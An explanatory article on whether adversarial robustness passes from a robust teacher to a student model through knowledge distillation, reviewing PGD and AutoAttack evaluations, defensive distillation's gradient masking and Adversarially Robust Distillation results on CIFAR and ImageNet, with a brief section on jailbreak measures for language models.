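# Transfer of adversarial robustness from teacher to student through distillation

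## What do robustness and distillation mean here?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to get a small, cheap model that behaves like a large, expensive one. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone has deliberately tampered with its input. Some developers who distill a robust teacher want the student to be robust as well. Since at least 2019, researchers have measured how much robustness passes from teacher to student in image classifiers. They began studying this more recently in language models, where the tampering takes the form of a prompt carefully worded to mislead the model.

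### Attacks on image classifiers

An image classifier turns an image's pixels into one score for each class. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the highest probability is the model's answer. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. In the best-known illustration, which the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints, an unnoticeable change to a photograph changes the model's answer from "panda" to "gibbon".

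Such changes are easy to compute. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is. An attacker can use the same calculus to find the input gradient, which is how the loss changes as each part of the input changes, and then change the picture so that the loss rises. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced a one-step attack that moves every pixel value by the same tiny amount in whichever direction raises the loss. One of the networks in that paper misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

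The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make to an input. For small images the usual budget is 8/255 per pixel value. Pixel values run from 0 to 255 in each colour channel, so the attacker may raise or lower each one by at most 8, about 3% of the range. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the standard budget for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes that much of this research uses. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and thousands of small changes in harmful directions add up.

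A classifier's natural accuracy is the percentage of unattacked test images it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the percentage it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack must be stated because a stronger one might succeed where it failed. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) therefore also reports certified accuracy, a stricter measure that counts only images for which a verifier has proved that no change within the attack budget can cause a misclassification, so it can never exceed accuracy under an attack within that budget.

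The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes the input gradient, moves each pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, brings any value that has left the budget back within it, and repeats. *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019) used 10 steps of 2/255 from a random starting point during training and a 20-step version for most of its tests.

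PGD can overestimate a model's robustness. When a classifier is extremely confident, its input gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020) showed this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* by dividing all of a published model's scores by a constant, which left its predictions unchanged but made PGD much more effective. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one of them using a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the scores. The third looks for the smallest change that flips the prediction, and the fourth searches at random without using gradients. AutoAttack counts the model as failing on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

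Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had claimed, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 percentage points. One model kept 89.48% accuracy against the first PGD variant and 0% against the second. PGD and AutoAttack figures are therefore not comparable, and where a study reports only PGD accuracy, the true robustness is probably somewhat lower.

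*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the models on RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, and its results give a reference point for good accuracy. The most robust CIFAR-10 model there, at a budget of 8/255, has 93.6% natural and 75.28% robust accuracy. The 98 models in that category average 87.49% natural and 53.44% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on unattacked images.

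### Adversarial training

Nearly all of those robust models owe their robustness to adversarial training, that is, to training on inputs attacked afresh at each step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

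Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x for an image, y for its true label, δ for the attacker's change to the image and L for the loss. The inner maximisation is the attack, a search for the allowed change that most increases the current model's loss, done in practice with a few steps of PGD. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss on the attacked images. The method is slow because each adjustment requires new attacks.

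Ordinary training has no inner half, so it can produce a network that is vulnerable to adversarial examples. If the training images are dots on a plane and the budget is a small square around each dot, ordinary training draws a border between the classes that separates the dots but may cut through the squares. Wherever it does, an adversarial example exists. A border that goes around every square is more intricate, so drawing it takes a larger network. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD assigned the same class to every image.

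Their best CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% natural accuracy and 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD. The same network had 95.2% natural accuracy when trained in the ordinary way. Adversarial training is also prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on new images while it still rises on the training images. In the example from *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, robust test accuracy jumps at epoch 100 (the hundredth pass through the training images), when the parameter updates become smaller, and then declines over the following epochs.

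### Distillation

Ordinary training uses a hard label for each image, which gives only the correct class. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, pointed out that a trained classifier's output contains much more information, because its probabilities for the wrong classes, though tiny, differ by large factors. For example, a picture of a BMW has a small chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot. The teacher's full set of probabilities is called the soft label.

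Take a classifier with three classes, cat, dog and truck, and two photographs that both show a cat. Suppose that the teacher scores the first photograph 10 for cat, 6 for dog and 0 for truck, and the second 10, 2 and 0. Dividing the scores by a number T, the temperature, before the softmax gives flatter probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where z_i is the score for class i. With these invented scores the labels come out as follows.

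| | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label, either photograph | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First photograph, T = 1 | 0.982 | 0.018 | under 0.0001 |
| First photograph, T = 4 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Second photograph, T = 1 | 0.9996 | 0.0003 | under 0.0001 |
| Second photograph, T = 4 | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

Both cats have the same hard label, but the soft labels place the first one much closer to the border with dogs. According to *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019), a student should pick up this kind of information from soft labels. At T = 1, the numbers carrying this information are too small to affect training much, so distillation uses a higher temperature.

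A student might instead score the first photograph 10 for cat, 0 for dog and 6 for truck, wrongly treating truck rather than dog as the class most similar to cat. Its hard-label loss is 0.018, the same as for a student that matches the teacher's scores, because this loss depends only on the probability of "cat". With the soft label at T = 4, its loss is 0.30, compared with 0 for the student that matches the teacher.

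The usual training objective mixes the two kinds of label:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{T}_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\big\|\,p^{T}_{\text{student}}(x)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,p_{\text{student}}(x)\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. CE, the cross-entropy, is the ordinary loss against the true label. The label weight λ is the share of the loss that comes from the true labels rather than the teacher. Goldblum and colleagues write α for the teacher's share, so their label weight is 1 − α. The factor T² is needed because raising the temperature shrinks the teacher's part of the training signal roughly in proportion to 1/T². Without it, changing the temperature would effectively change the label weight too. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results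 with a considerably lower weight on the true labels than on the teacher's probabilities. Goldblum and colleagues set the label weight to zero unless they say otherwise.

Every x in this formula is an ordinary image, so the student sees only unattacked inputs. This is clean-input distillation. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) describes adversarial distillation, in which the student also trains on attacked inputs. The first such method was ARD, introduced by Goldblum and colleagues.

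### The same terms for language models

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one, so it resembles a classifier with tens of thousands of classes, run once per token. A refusal is a reply in which the model declines a harmful request. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, and a hardened model is one trained specifically to resist jailbreaks.

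Jailbreaks are the counterpart of adversarial examples, but they have no agreed perturbation budget. An attacker may rewrite the request at any length and in any style, so a statement like "robust at 8/255" has no equivalent.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers; lower is safer. Researchers send the model a fixed list of requests, such as the 440 base prompts of SORRY-Bench, which *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses along with other lists, and a second model classifies the replies. The classifier has to consider more than the opening words, because a harmful reply can begin like a refusal. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) prints a reply that apologizes and then offers general information about the tools the user had asked for, which the classifier rightly counted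 as harmful. The rate also depends on how the requests are worded. For the small model Gemma-2-2B-IT, *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) reports 19.77% when harmful requests are phrased as questions and 31.59% when they are in slang. Like robust accuracy, the rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attack was used.

Language models are distilled in two main ways. A developer with direct access to the teacher can record its probabilities at every token and use the loss above, with tokens in place of classes. A developer who reaches the teacher only through a public service usually gets only text, and trains the student to reproduce it. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) used this second method, with answers from OpenAI's o1-mini. Training on text is a form of hard-label distillation. Suppose that,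 for the first word of its reply to some prompt, the teacher gives a probability of 0.9 to a word that opens a refusal and 0.1 to "Sure". Training on probabilities gives the student both numbers, while training on text gives it only the word the teacher produced, and it would take many replies to the same prompt to estimate the probabilities.

The developer also chooses whose text the two models are compared on. In on-policy distillation, which *Can Native Safety Travel?* applies to safety, the student writes the reply and training pulls its probabilities towards the teacher's throughout, so the student gets corrections in contexts that its own writing creates.

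### Copying a model into a new one

A converted successor is a new model, often of a different architecture, that a developer trains to take over the behaviour of an existing one. The most obvious reason to make one is to reduce the computation needed to run the model. The student in the experiments of Goldblum and colleagues, a network designed for phones, has about 5% of the parameters of their largest teacher and needs about 1.4% of the arithmetic for each image. Distillation can also shorten training. Adversarial training of that small network took them 41 hours on one graphics processor, while clean-input distillation from an existing robust teacher took 5 hours. A developer may also have found a better design and not want to repeat the work that went into the old model, including the work of making it robust. Distillation suits this purpose because it needs only the teacher's outputs.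 *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) describes it as extracting class knowledge from probabilities and transferring it to a different architecture.

Hinton and colleagues argued that distillation should work because a model's knowledge can be thought of as a mapping from inputs to outputs. People tend to identify that knowledge with the model's parameter values, they wrote, which makes it hard to see how its form could change while the knowledge stays the same. If knowledge is the mapping, a student that copied the teacher's mapping perfectly would be robust on exactly the same inputs as the teacher, even if its internal structure were different.

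No student copies its teacher perfectly, though. It learns to match the teacher only on its training inputs, but it can sometimes generalise well to others. Hinton and colleagues distilled a classifier of handwritten digits after removing every 3 from the student's training images. Once they had corrected the student's bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the threes in the test set. A student trained only on 7s and 8s, with a similar correction, classified 86.8% of all test digits correctly.

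However, those unseen digits were ordinary images that nobody had picked to make the student fail. An attacker searches near each image for the points where the student does worst, and clean-input distillation has not corrected the student at any of them. Distillation trains the student to agree with the teacher on some inputs, but robustness depends on how the student behaves on others. How much does agreement on the training inputs tell us about behaviour on the others?

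## Does a student become robust by copying a robust teacher on ordinary inputs?

In 2015, Nicolas Papernot and colleagues became the first to claim that distillation makes networks robust. In their method, defensive distillation, an ordinary, non-robust network teaches a second network of the same size. The results looked excellent for several months, until two other researchers showed that the method had mostly disabled the attacks used to test it. Anyone measuring how much robustness a student inherits can also mistake failed attacks for robustness.

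### Defensive distillation

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* sets out four steps:

1. Train a network on hard labels, dividing its scores by a high temperature T before the softmax.
2. Run this network on every training image at the same T and record its probabilities.
3. Train a second network with the same architecture on those soft labels, again at T.
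4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues reasoned that hard labels push a network towards complete confidence in one class, even for an image that has features of two. Soft labels remove that pressure, so they expected the second network to be smoother, meaning that its output would change less when the input changed slightly. They supported this with a formula for how much the probability of class i changes when pixel value j changes:

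$$\partial_j\, p_i = \frac{p_i}{T}\Big(\partial_j z_i - \sum_{l} p_l\, \partial_j z_l\Big)$$

Here the z's are the network's scores, the p's are its probabilities at temperature T, and ∂ⱼ is the rate at which a quantity changes as pixel value j changes. If the scores stay the same, a higher T makes each derivative smaller. But the formula describes the network during training, and the temperature is 1 when the network is in use. Papernot and colleagues thought the weights would keep the network smooth at that temperature, though they wrote that this needed more formal analysis.

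They tested the method on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Their attack makes large changes to a few pixel values to make the network assign the image to a wrong class chosen in advance. They made 900 attempts per network (100 images with nine wrong classes each) and counted an attempt as failed if it needed more than 112 changes. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

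| Distillation temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unattacked images fell by less than 1.4 points at every temperature, but the input gradients almost disappeared. At T = 100, 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images had an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with 8 for the undistilled network.

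Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why the gradients had vanished. A network trained at T = 100 has its scores divided by 100, so it learns to produce much larger scores to reach the same confidence. On MNIST, they found that the sum of the scores' absolute values averaged 5.8 for an undistilled network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. When the network is used, the temperature is 1, so these larger scores are no longer divided.

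The cat photograph from the previous section has scores of 10 for cat, 6 for dog and 0 for truck, which give "dog" a probability of 0.018 at T = 1. If the scores are 100 times larger, at 1,000, 600 and 0, the probability of "dog" is e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds both that probability and the gradient to zero. The same failure makes PGD overestimate the robustness of very confident models. The adversarial examples still exist, because multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change which class comes first. Researchers call this gradient masking. The formula above does not account for it because it holds the scores fixed, while in practice they grow roughly in proportion to T and cancel the factor 1/T.

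The remedy is to divide the scores by a constant (here T) before computing the gradient, as Croce and Hein later did. With this and two smaller changes to the attack, Carlini and Wagner fooled the distilled MNIST network on 96.4% of images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The same attack succeeded on 86% of images against an undistilled network and had to change more pixels. They noted that this comparison was not entirely fair, since they had adapted the attack to distilled networks. A follow-up paper, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), describes the defence as essentially a reconfiguration of the network's last layer, and an attacker can undo that by rescaling the scores.

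In a longer paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner built three new attacks, which respectively minimise the number of changed pixels, the overall distance from the original image and the largest change to any one pixel value. All three succeeded on every image tested from both datasets. Distillation made the attacks slightly harder. On CIFAR-10, the average change that the third attack needed rose from 0.013 to 0.023, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. That is still below the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031.

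When Carlini and Wagner raised the temperature from 1 to 100 on MNIST, the older attack failed more and more often, as Papernot's group had found. With the new attack, there was almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner also computed adversarial examples on an ordinary network, without using the distilled network's gradients, and selected ones that the ordinary network misclassified with high confidence. These fooled the distilled network too. The one-step attack from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* still failed after the division by T, and they said that they did not know why.

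There was reason to doubt defensive distillation from the start, because its teacher is an ordinary, vulnerable network and a student that copied it perfectly would have all its weaknesses. Papernot and colleagues accepted that ideal training would make the student converge to the teacher, and attributed the difference they observed to imperfect training.

Goldblum and colleagues tested distillation from a vulnerable teacher, a ResNet18 (an image network with about 11 million parameters) trained in the ordinary way. It had 94.75% natural accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy against 20-step PGD. A second ResNet18 distilled from it reached 94.92% natural accuracy, and MobileNetV2, a phone network with about 2.3 million parameters, reached 93.53%. Both students had 0.0% robust accuracy. PGD succeeded even though they were distilled at a temperature of 30, probably because the teacher's scores were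 of ordinary size and the students learned to match them.

### Students of robust teachers

Goldblum and colleagues then repeated the experiment with robust teachers. The students still saw only ordinary images, and the label weight was zero. Two of the teachers were trained with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. A third was trained with TRADES, a variant that teaches the network to classify ordinary images correctly and to give similar probabilities for an image and its attacked version. WideResNet is a large network with about 46 million parameters. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, many of which look alike.

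| Teacher | Student | Teacher's natural / robust accuracy | Student's natural / robust accuracy | Share of robust accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | ResNet18 | 76.54% / 44.46% | 76.13% / 40.13% | 90% |
| ResNet18 | MobileNetV2 | 76.54% / 44.46% | 76.86% / 38.21% | 86% |
| WideResNet, TRADES | MobileNetV2 | 84.92% / 56.61% | 85.6% / 21.69% | 38% |
| WideResNet | MobileNetV2 | 84.41% / 45.75% | 92.49% / 5.46% | 12% |
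| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | MobileNetV2 | 59.9% / 28.36% | 25.54% / 1.30% | 5% |

The last column is the student's robust accuracy divided by the teacher's. In the best cases, the student kept nearly all of the teacher's robust accuracy without training on any attacked images. MobileNetV2 reached 46.90% when Goldblum and colleagues trained it adversarially without a teacher, so copying the ResNet18 gave it about four-fifths of the robustness that adversarial training did, with a small fraction of the computation if the robust teacher already exists.

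The other rows are much less encouraging. A teacher's robust accuracy is a poor predictor of its student's. The adversarially trained ResNet18 and WideResNet have almost the same robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 (44.46% and 45.75%), but their MobileNetV2 students have 38.21% and 5.46%. The WideResNet's student also has natural accuracy eight points higher than its teacher's. A student that had copied its teacher's behaviour on new images would have copied its mistakes too, so this one must have learned a rather different function that agrees with the teacher on the training images.

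The CIFAR-100 student failed differently because it had hardly learned the task, reaching a natural accuracy of only 25.54%. Robust accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy, so its robust accuracy of 1.30% reflects poor classification as well as vulnerability to adversarial examples.

Gradient masking does not seem to explain most of these students' robustness, because the robustness does not depend on temperature in the way that defensive distillation's did. With the ResNet18 teacher and the MobileNetV2 student, robust accuracy was 35.44% at T = 1 and between 38.2% and 38.7% at every temperature tested from 10 to 100. Most of the robustness was therefore already present at T = 1, where training does not divide the scores and so does not inflate them. However, Goldblum and colleagues tested these students only with 20-step PGD, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower.

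### Why agreement on the training images is not enough

A very small example shows how a student can match its teacher perfectly and still be easy to attack. Suppose that an input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and that a model answers "class A" if its score is positive and "class B" if it is negative. The two models are:

$$f(x) = x_1 \;\;\text{(teacher)}, \qquad g(x) = x_1 + 10\,x_2 \;\;\text{(student)}$$

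Suppose also that x₂ is 0 in every training input. Then f and g give identical scores on all the training data, so the distillation loss is zero and training has no error to correct.

Both models score the input (1, 0) as 1. If an attacker can move each number by up to 0.2, the worst it can do to the teacher is lower x₁ to 0.8, which gives a score of 0.8, still class A. Against the student, the attacker can lower x₁ to 0.8 and x₂ to −0.2, which gives 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 and changes the answer to class B.

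More generally, a student with the score x₁ + c·x₂ matches the teacher on the training data for any c. At the input (1, 0), an attacker with budget ε can lower the student's score by ε(1 + |c|), so the student resists attacks only while ε is below 1/(1 + |c|). That limit is 1 for the teacher, where c = 0, and about 0.09 for the student with c = 10. Gradient descent leaves c at its initial value, because the update to c is proportional to x₂, which is always zero in the training data.

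In photographs, x₂ corresponds to patterns of small pixel changes that ordinary pictures do not contain, and an image with thousands of pixel values has room for a great many of them. Shao, Yi and colleagues (2021), in *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?*, make the same point in general terms. The difference between the student's scores and the teacher's can be zero at every training input while its slope there is unconstrained. In the example, the difference is 10·x₂, which has a slope of 10. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, extends the argument to distillation as a whole. A student that matches the teacher on the outputs its developer chose to compare may still differ in calibration, privacy or behavior under attack, and its accuracy will not reveal this.

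Goldblum and colleagues illustrated the effect with a 10-layer teacher and a 5-layer student that classified dots on a plane. Every network classified all the dots correctly. The decision boundary of the student distilled from the robust teacher crossed fewer of the squares around the dots than an ordinary network's did, but still crossed some.

The toy example is extreme because it assumes that x₂ never varies. If some training inputs had x₂ = 0.05, the student with c = 10 would differ from its teacher by 0.5 on them, and training would push c towards zero. More varied training inputs should therefore give a more robust student. Goldblum and colleagues found this in their experiments when they also trained the student to match the teacher on altered copies of the training images.

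| Added training images | Student's robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 32.05% |
| Mirrored images | 35.39% |
| Randomly cropped images | 37.31% |
| Mirrored and cropped images | 38.21% |
| Adversarial examples made against the teacher | 38.33% |

(The paper labels this teacher a WideResNet, but that is probably a slip, because the figures for mirrored and cropped images are identical to those for the ResNet18 teacher.) Mirroring and cropping added about six points of robust accuracy and changed natural accuracy by only about one point. Adding adversarial examples made against the teacher gave almost no further gain and slowed training a great deal. One possible reason is that the teacher does worst on these inputs, while the student's weak points may be elsewhere. In the toy example, an attack on the teacher would change only x₁ and leave x₂ at 0.

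### The weight on the true labels

The CIFAR-10 students described so far were all trained with a label weight of zero. The usual objective includes the true labels, though, because they tend to improve natural accuracy. Goldblum and colleagues varied the label weight with the ResNet18 teacher and the MobileNetV2 student.

| Teacher's share of the loss | Label weight | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
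|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 76.86% | 38.21% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 82.93% | 28.36% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 91.58% | 9.65% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 92.34% | 7.96% |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 92.33% | 7.54% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 92.14% | 2.73% |

A label weight of 1% lowered the student's robust accuracy by about ten points, and a weight of 5% eliminated three-quarters of it. Natural accuracy rose by almost 15 points over the same range and then stayed level.

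Goldblum and colleagues call this a trade-off between robustness and accuracy but do not explain it. The toy example suggests a mechanism. Suppose that x₂ is slightly informative about the class, with a value of 0.05 for inputs in class A and −0.05 for inputs in class B. For the class A input (1, 0.05), the teacher's score is 1 and its loss against the true label is 0.31, while the student with c = 10 has a score of 1.5 and a loss of 0.20. The label term therefore favours a large c, because x₂ helps to identify the class on ordinary inputs. But an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can lower x₁ to 0.8 and x₂ to −0.15, which brings the student's score down to −0.7.

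A robust teacher has learned to ignore clues like x₂, and the teacher's part of the loss pulls c back towards zero. Image datasets probably contain many such clues, each too weak for a person to notice, and training on labels encourages a student to use all of them. That would explain why the student's natural accuracy rises while its robust accuracy falls, but not why 1% is enough to lower robust accuracy so much. The experiment also has only one teacher and one student.

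### Do Shao and colleagues contradict this?

Shao and colleagues concluded that standard distillation fails to preserve robustness, whereas Goldblum and colleagues concluded that a student can inherit much of it. Shao and colleagues' clearest evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, where they distilled an adversarially trained ResNet50 into a ResNet18. Against 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.003, less than one of the 255 brightness levels, the teacher had 59.4% robust accuracy, the student 1.5%, and an undistilled ResNet18 2.0%. Even at a budget of 0.001, the student was hardly better than the undistilled network (25.7% against 24.9%), so by this measure it had inherited practically nothing.

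However, Shao and colleagues gave the true labels half of the weight in the loss. In the sweep by Goldblum and colleagues above, the same label weight left the student with 2.73% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with the teacher that otherwise passed on the most robustness. A more direct comparison is possible because both groups distilled a TRADES WideResNet into MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10. The teachers have identical natural accuracy (84.92%) and almost identical robust accuracy, so they may well be the same network. With a label weight of zero, Goldblum and colleagues got a student with 21.69% robust accuracy at 8/255. Shao and colleagues, with a label weight of 0.5, got 5.97%. The training schedules were nearly the same. Temperature may have differed, but it changed robust accuracy by little more than three points in the sweep, so the labels probably account for most of the gap of almost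 16 points.

Shao and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 student at smaller budgets, where it did inherit something.

| Budget | Teacher | Distilled MobileNetV2 | Undistilled MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 84.92% | 92.56% | 91.82% |
| 1/255 | 82.36% | 42.74% | 7.43% |
| 2/255 | 79.35% | 24.63% | 1.11% |
| 4/255 | 72.28% | 12.55% | 0.00% |
| 8/255 | 56.68% | 5.97% | 0.00% |

At 1/255, the distilled student was almost six times as robust as the undistilled one, but only about half as robust as its teacher. So a student can gain some resistance to very weak attacks even with half of the loss on the true labels, and testing only at 8/255 would mostly miss it.

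The choice of teacher also makes a large difference, even without labels. With the label weight set to zero, the three CIFAR-10 teachers of Goldblum and colleagues produced MobileNetV2 students with 38.21%, 21.69% and 5.46% robust accuracy. The papers therefore disagree partly because they used different teachers and partly because they define standard distillation differently. Shao and colleagues followed the more common practice, so a developer who distills a robust classifier with an off-the-shelf recipe should expect a result closer to theirs.

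Neither group distilled on ImageNet with a label weight of zero, so the ImageNet result does not separate the effect of the labels from that of the dataset. The closest evidence, from CIFAR-100, suggests that removing the labels might not help. Shao and colleagues kept the labels because they considered them critical for natural accuracy, and the CIFAR-100 student trained without them reached a natural accuracy of only 25.54%. With a label weight of 0.05, natural accuracy rose to 75.94% but robust accuracy fell to 0.02%. With a weight of 0.07, the figures were 76.38% and 0.00%. None of the three settings gave a student that was both accurate and robust, which was one reason Goldblum and colleagues began attacking the student during training.

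## What changes when the student is attacked during distillation?

In Adversarially Robust Distillation (ARD), Goldblum and colleagues attack the student during training and train it on the perturbed inputs the attack finds. On CIFAR-100, where their students distilled on clean inputs had been either inaccurate or not robust, an ARD student reached 27.64% robust accuracy, close to its teacher's 28.36%. The same small network reached 22.80% through adversarial training without a teacher, so the teacher added only about five points.

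### How ARD works

For every batch of training images, the developer does four things:

1. Run the teacher on the ordinary images and record its probabilities.
2. Attack the student's current weights. For each image, 10-step PGD searches for the change within 8/255 that most increases the student's loss against the true label.
3. Compare the student's probabilities on the attacked image with the teacher's probabilities on the ordinary one.
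4. Adjust the student's weights to reduce the difference. Then take the next batch and attack again, because the old attacks no longer fit the new weights.

With the same symbols as in the ordinary distillation loss, the objective is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ARD}} = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{T}_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\big\|\,p^{T}_{\text{student}}(x+\delta)\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,p_{\text{student}}(x)\big)$$

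$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta'\|\le\varepsilon}\; \mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,p_{\text{student}}(x+\delta')\big)$$

ARD differs from ordinary distillation only in the perturbation δ added to the student's input. If the label weight λ is zero, it differs from adversarial training only in the target. Adversarial training trains the student to predict "cat" with complete confidence for every allowed perturbation of a cat photograph, while ARD trains it to match the teacher's soft label for the original photograph, which might be 69% cat and 25% dog. The teacher labels only unperturbed images, so a developer can compute its outputs once and store them.

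In the two-number example from the previous section, clean-input distillation could not remove the 10·x₂ term from the student's score. ARD's attack on the student moves the input from (1, 0) to (0.8, −0.2), where the student's score is −1.2. The target is the teacher's score at the original point, which is 1. The loss is now large and x₂ is no longer zero, so training reduces the factor of 10.

### How much the teacher adds

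The table gives the results of Goldblum and colleagues for MobileNetV2, with 20-step PGD as the test.

| Dataset | Training method | Teacher (its robust accuracy) | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean-input distillation | TRADES WideResNet (56.61%) | 85.6% | 21.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | None | 80.50% | 46.90% |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | None | 83.59% | 44.79% |
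| CIFAR-10 | ARD | TRADES WideResNet (56.61%) | 82.63% | 50.42% |
| CIFAR-10 | ARD | Adversarially trained ResNet18 (44.46%) | 79.47% | 50.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | ARD | Ordinary ResNet18 (0.0%) | 84.18% | 44.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial training | None | 55.62% | 22.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | ARD | Adversarially trained WideResNet (28.36%) | 55.47% | 27.64% |

Attacking the student during distillation raised its robust accuracy from 21.69% to 50.42% with the same teacher. Adversarial training without a teacher reached 46.90%, so the teacher added 3.5 points on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it added 4.8. The teacher adds little to an attacked student because a good teacher can supply much of the same robustness that attacks do. Distillation on clean inputs from the robust ResNet18 gave a student 38.21% robust accuracy without any attacks.

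Among the robust teachers, the teacher's own robust accuracy hardly affected the student's. The WideResNet is 12 points more robust than the ResNet18, but their students differ by 0.2 points. With an ordinary ResNet18 as teacher, which has no robustness, the student reached 44.61%, about two points worse than adversarial training alone and almost six points worse than ARD with the robust ResNet18.

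Zi, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation*, measured the same effect with AutoAttack. They trained a ResNet18 student with their own variant of ARD and changed only the kind of soft label. The student's accuracy under attack was 51.49% with labels from a robust WideResNet and 42.87% with labels from an ordinary network. It was 47.88% with label smoothing, which needs no teacher and spreads a little of the true class's probability evenly over the other classes. Soft labels alone are therefore of limited use. The ordinary network's labels did worse than smoothing, and Zi and colleagues observed that its probabilities are more concentrated on the true class.

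ARD kept its advantage over adversarial training under longer attacks. Against 1,000-step PGD, the MobileNetV2 student of the TRADES WideResNet had 49.98% accuracy and the adversarially trained network had 46.51%. Zi and colleagues made a stricter comparison, using AutoAttack and the better of the two teacher-free methods, for ResNet18 and MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, ARD reached 49.19% and TRADES 49.23%, so the teacher gave no advantage. In the other three cases, ARD was ahead by 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points.

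### Why a student can be more robust than its teacher

In the table above, the adversarially trained ResNet18 has 44.46% robust accuracy and its MobileNetV2 student has 50.22%. Goldblum and colleagues also distilled networks into fresh copies of the same architecture. Robust accuracy rose from 44.46% to 51.21% for ResNet18 and from 46.90% to 47.95% for MobileNetV2. ResNet18's natural accuracy also rose, from 76.54% to 79.49%. Because teacher and student had the same architecture, a smaller or different design cannot explain these gains.

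This happens because ARD trains the student to give the same answer on an attacked image that the teacher gives on the original, so the teacher's failures under attack never enter the training. A student that did this perfectly on the test images would withstand attacks on every image that the teacher classifies correctly without an attack, which for this ResNet18 is 76.54% of them.

So even an exact copy of the teacher has a nonzero loss. In the two-number example, the copy scores 0.8 after the attacker lowers x₁ to 0.8, while the target is still 1. Training keeps pushing the student towards giving the same score throughout the square, which the teacher does not do.

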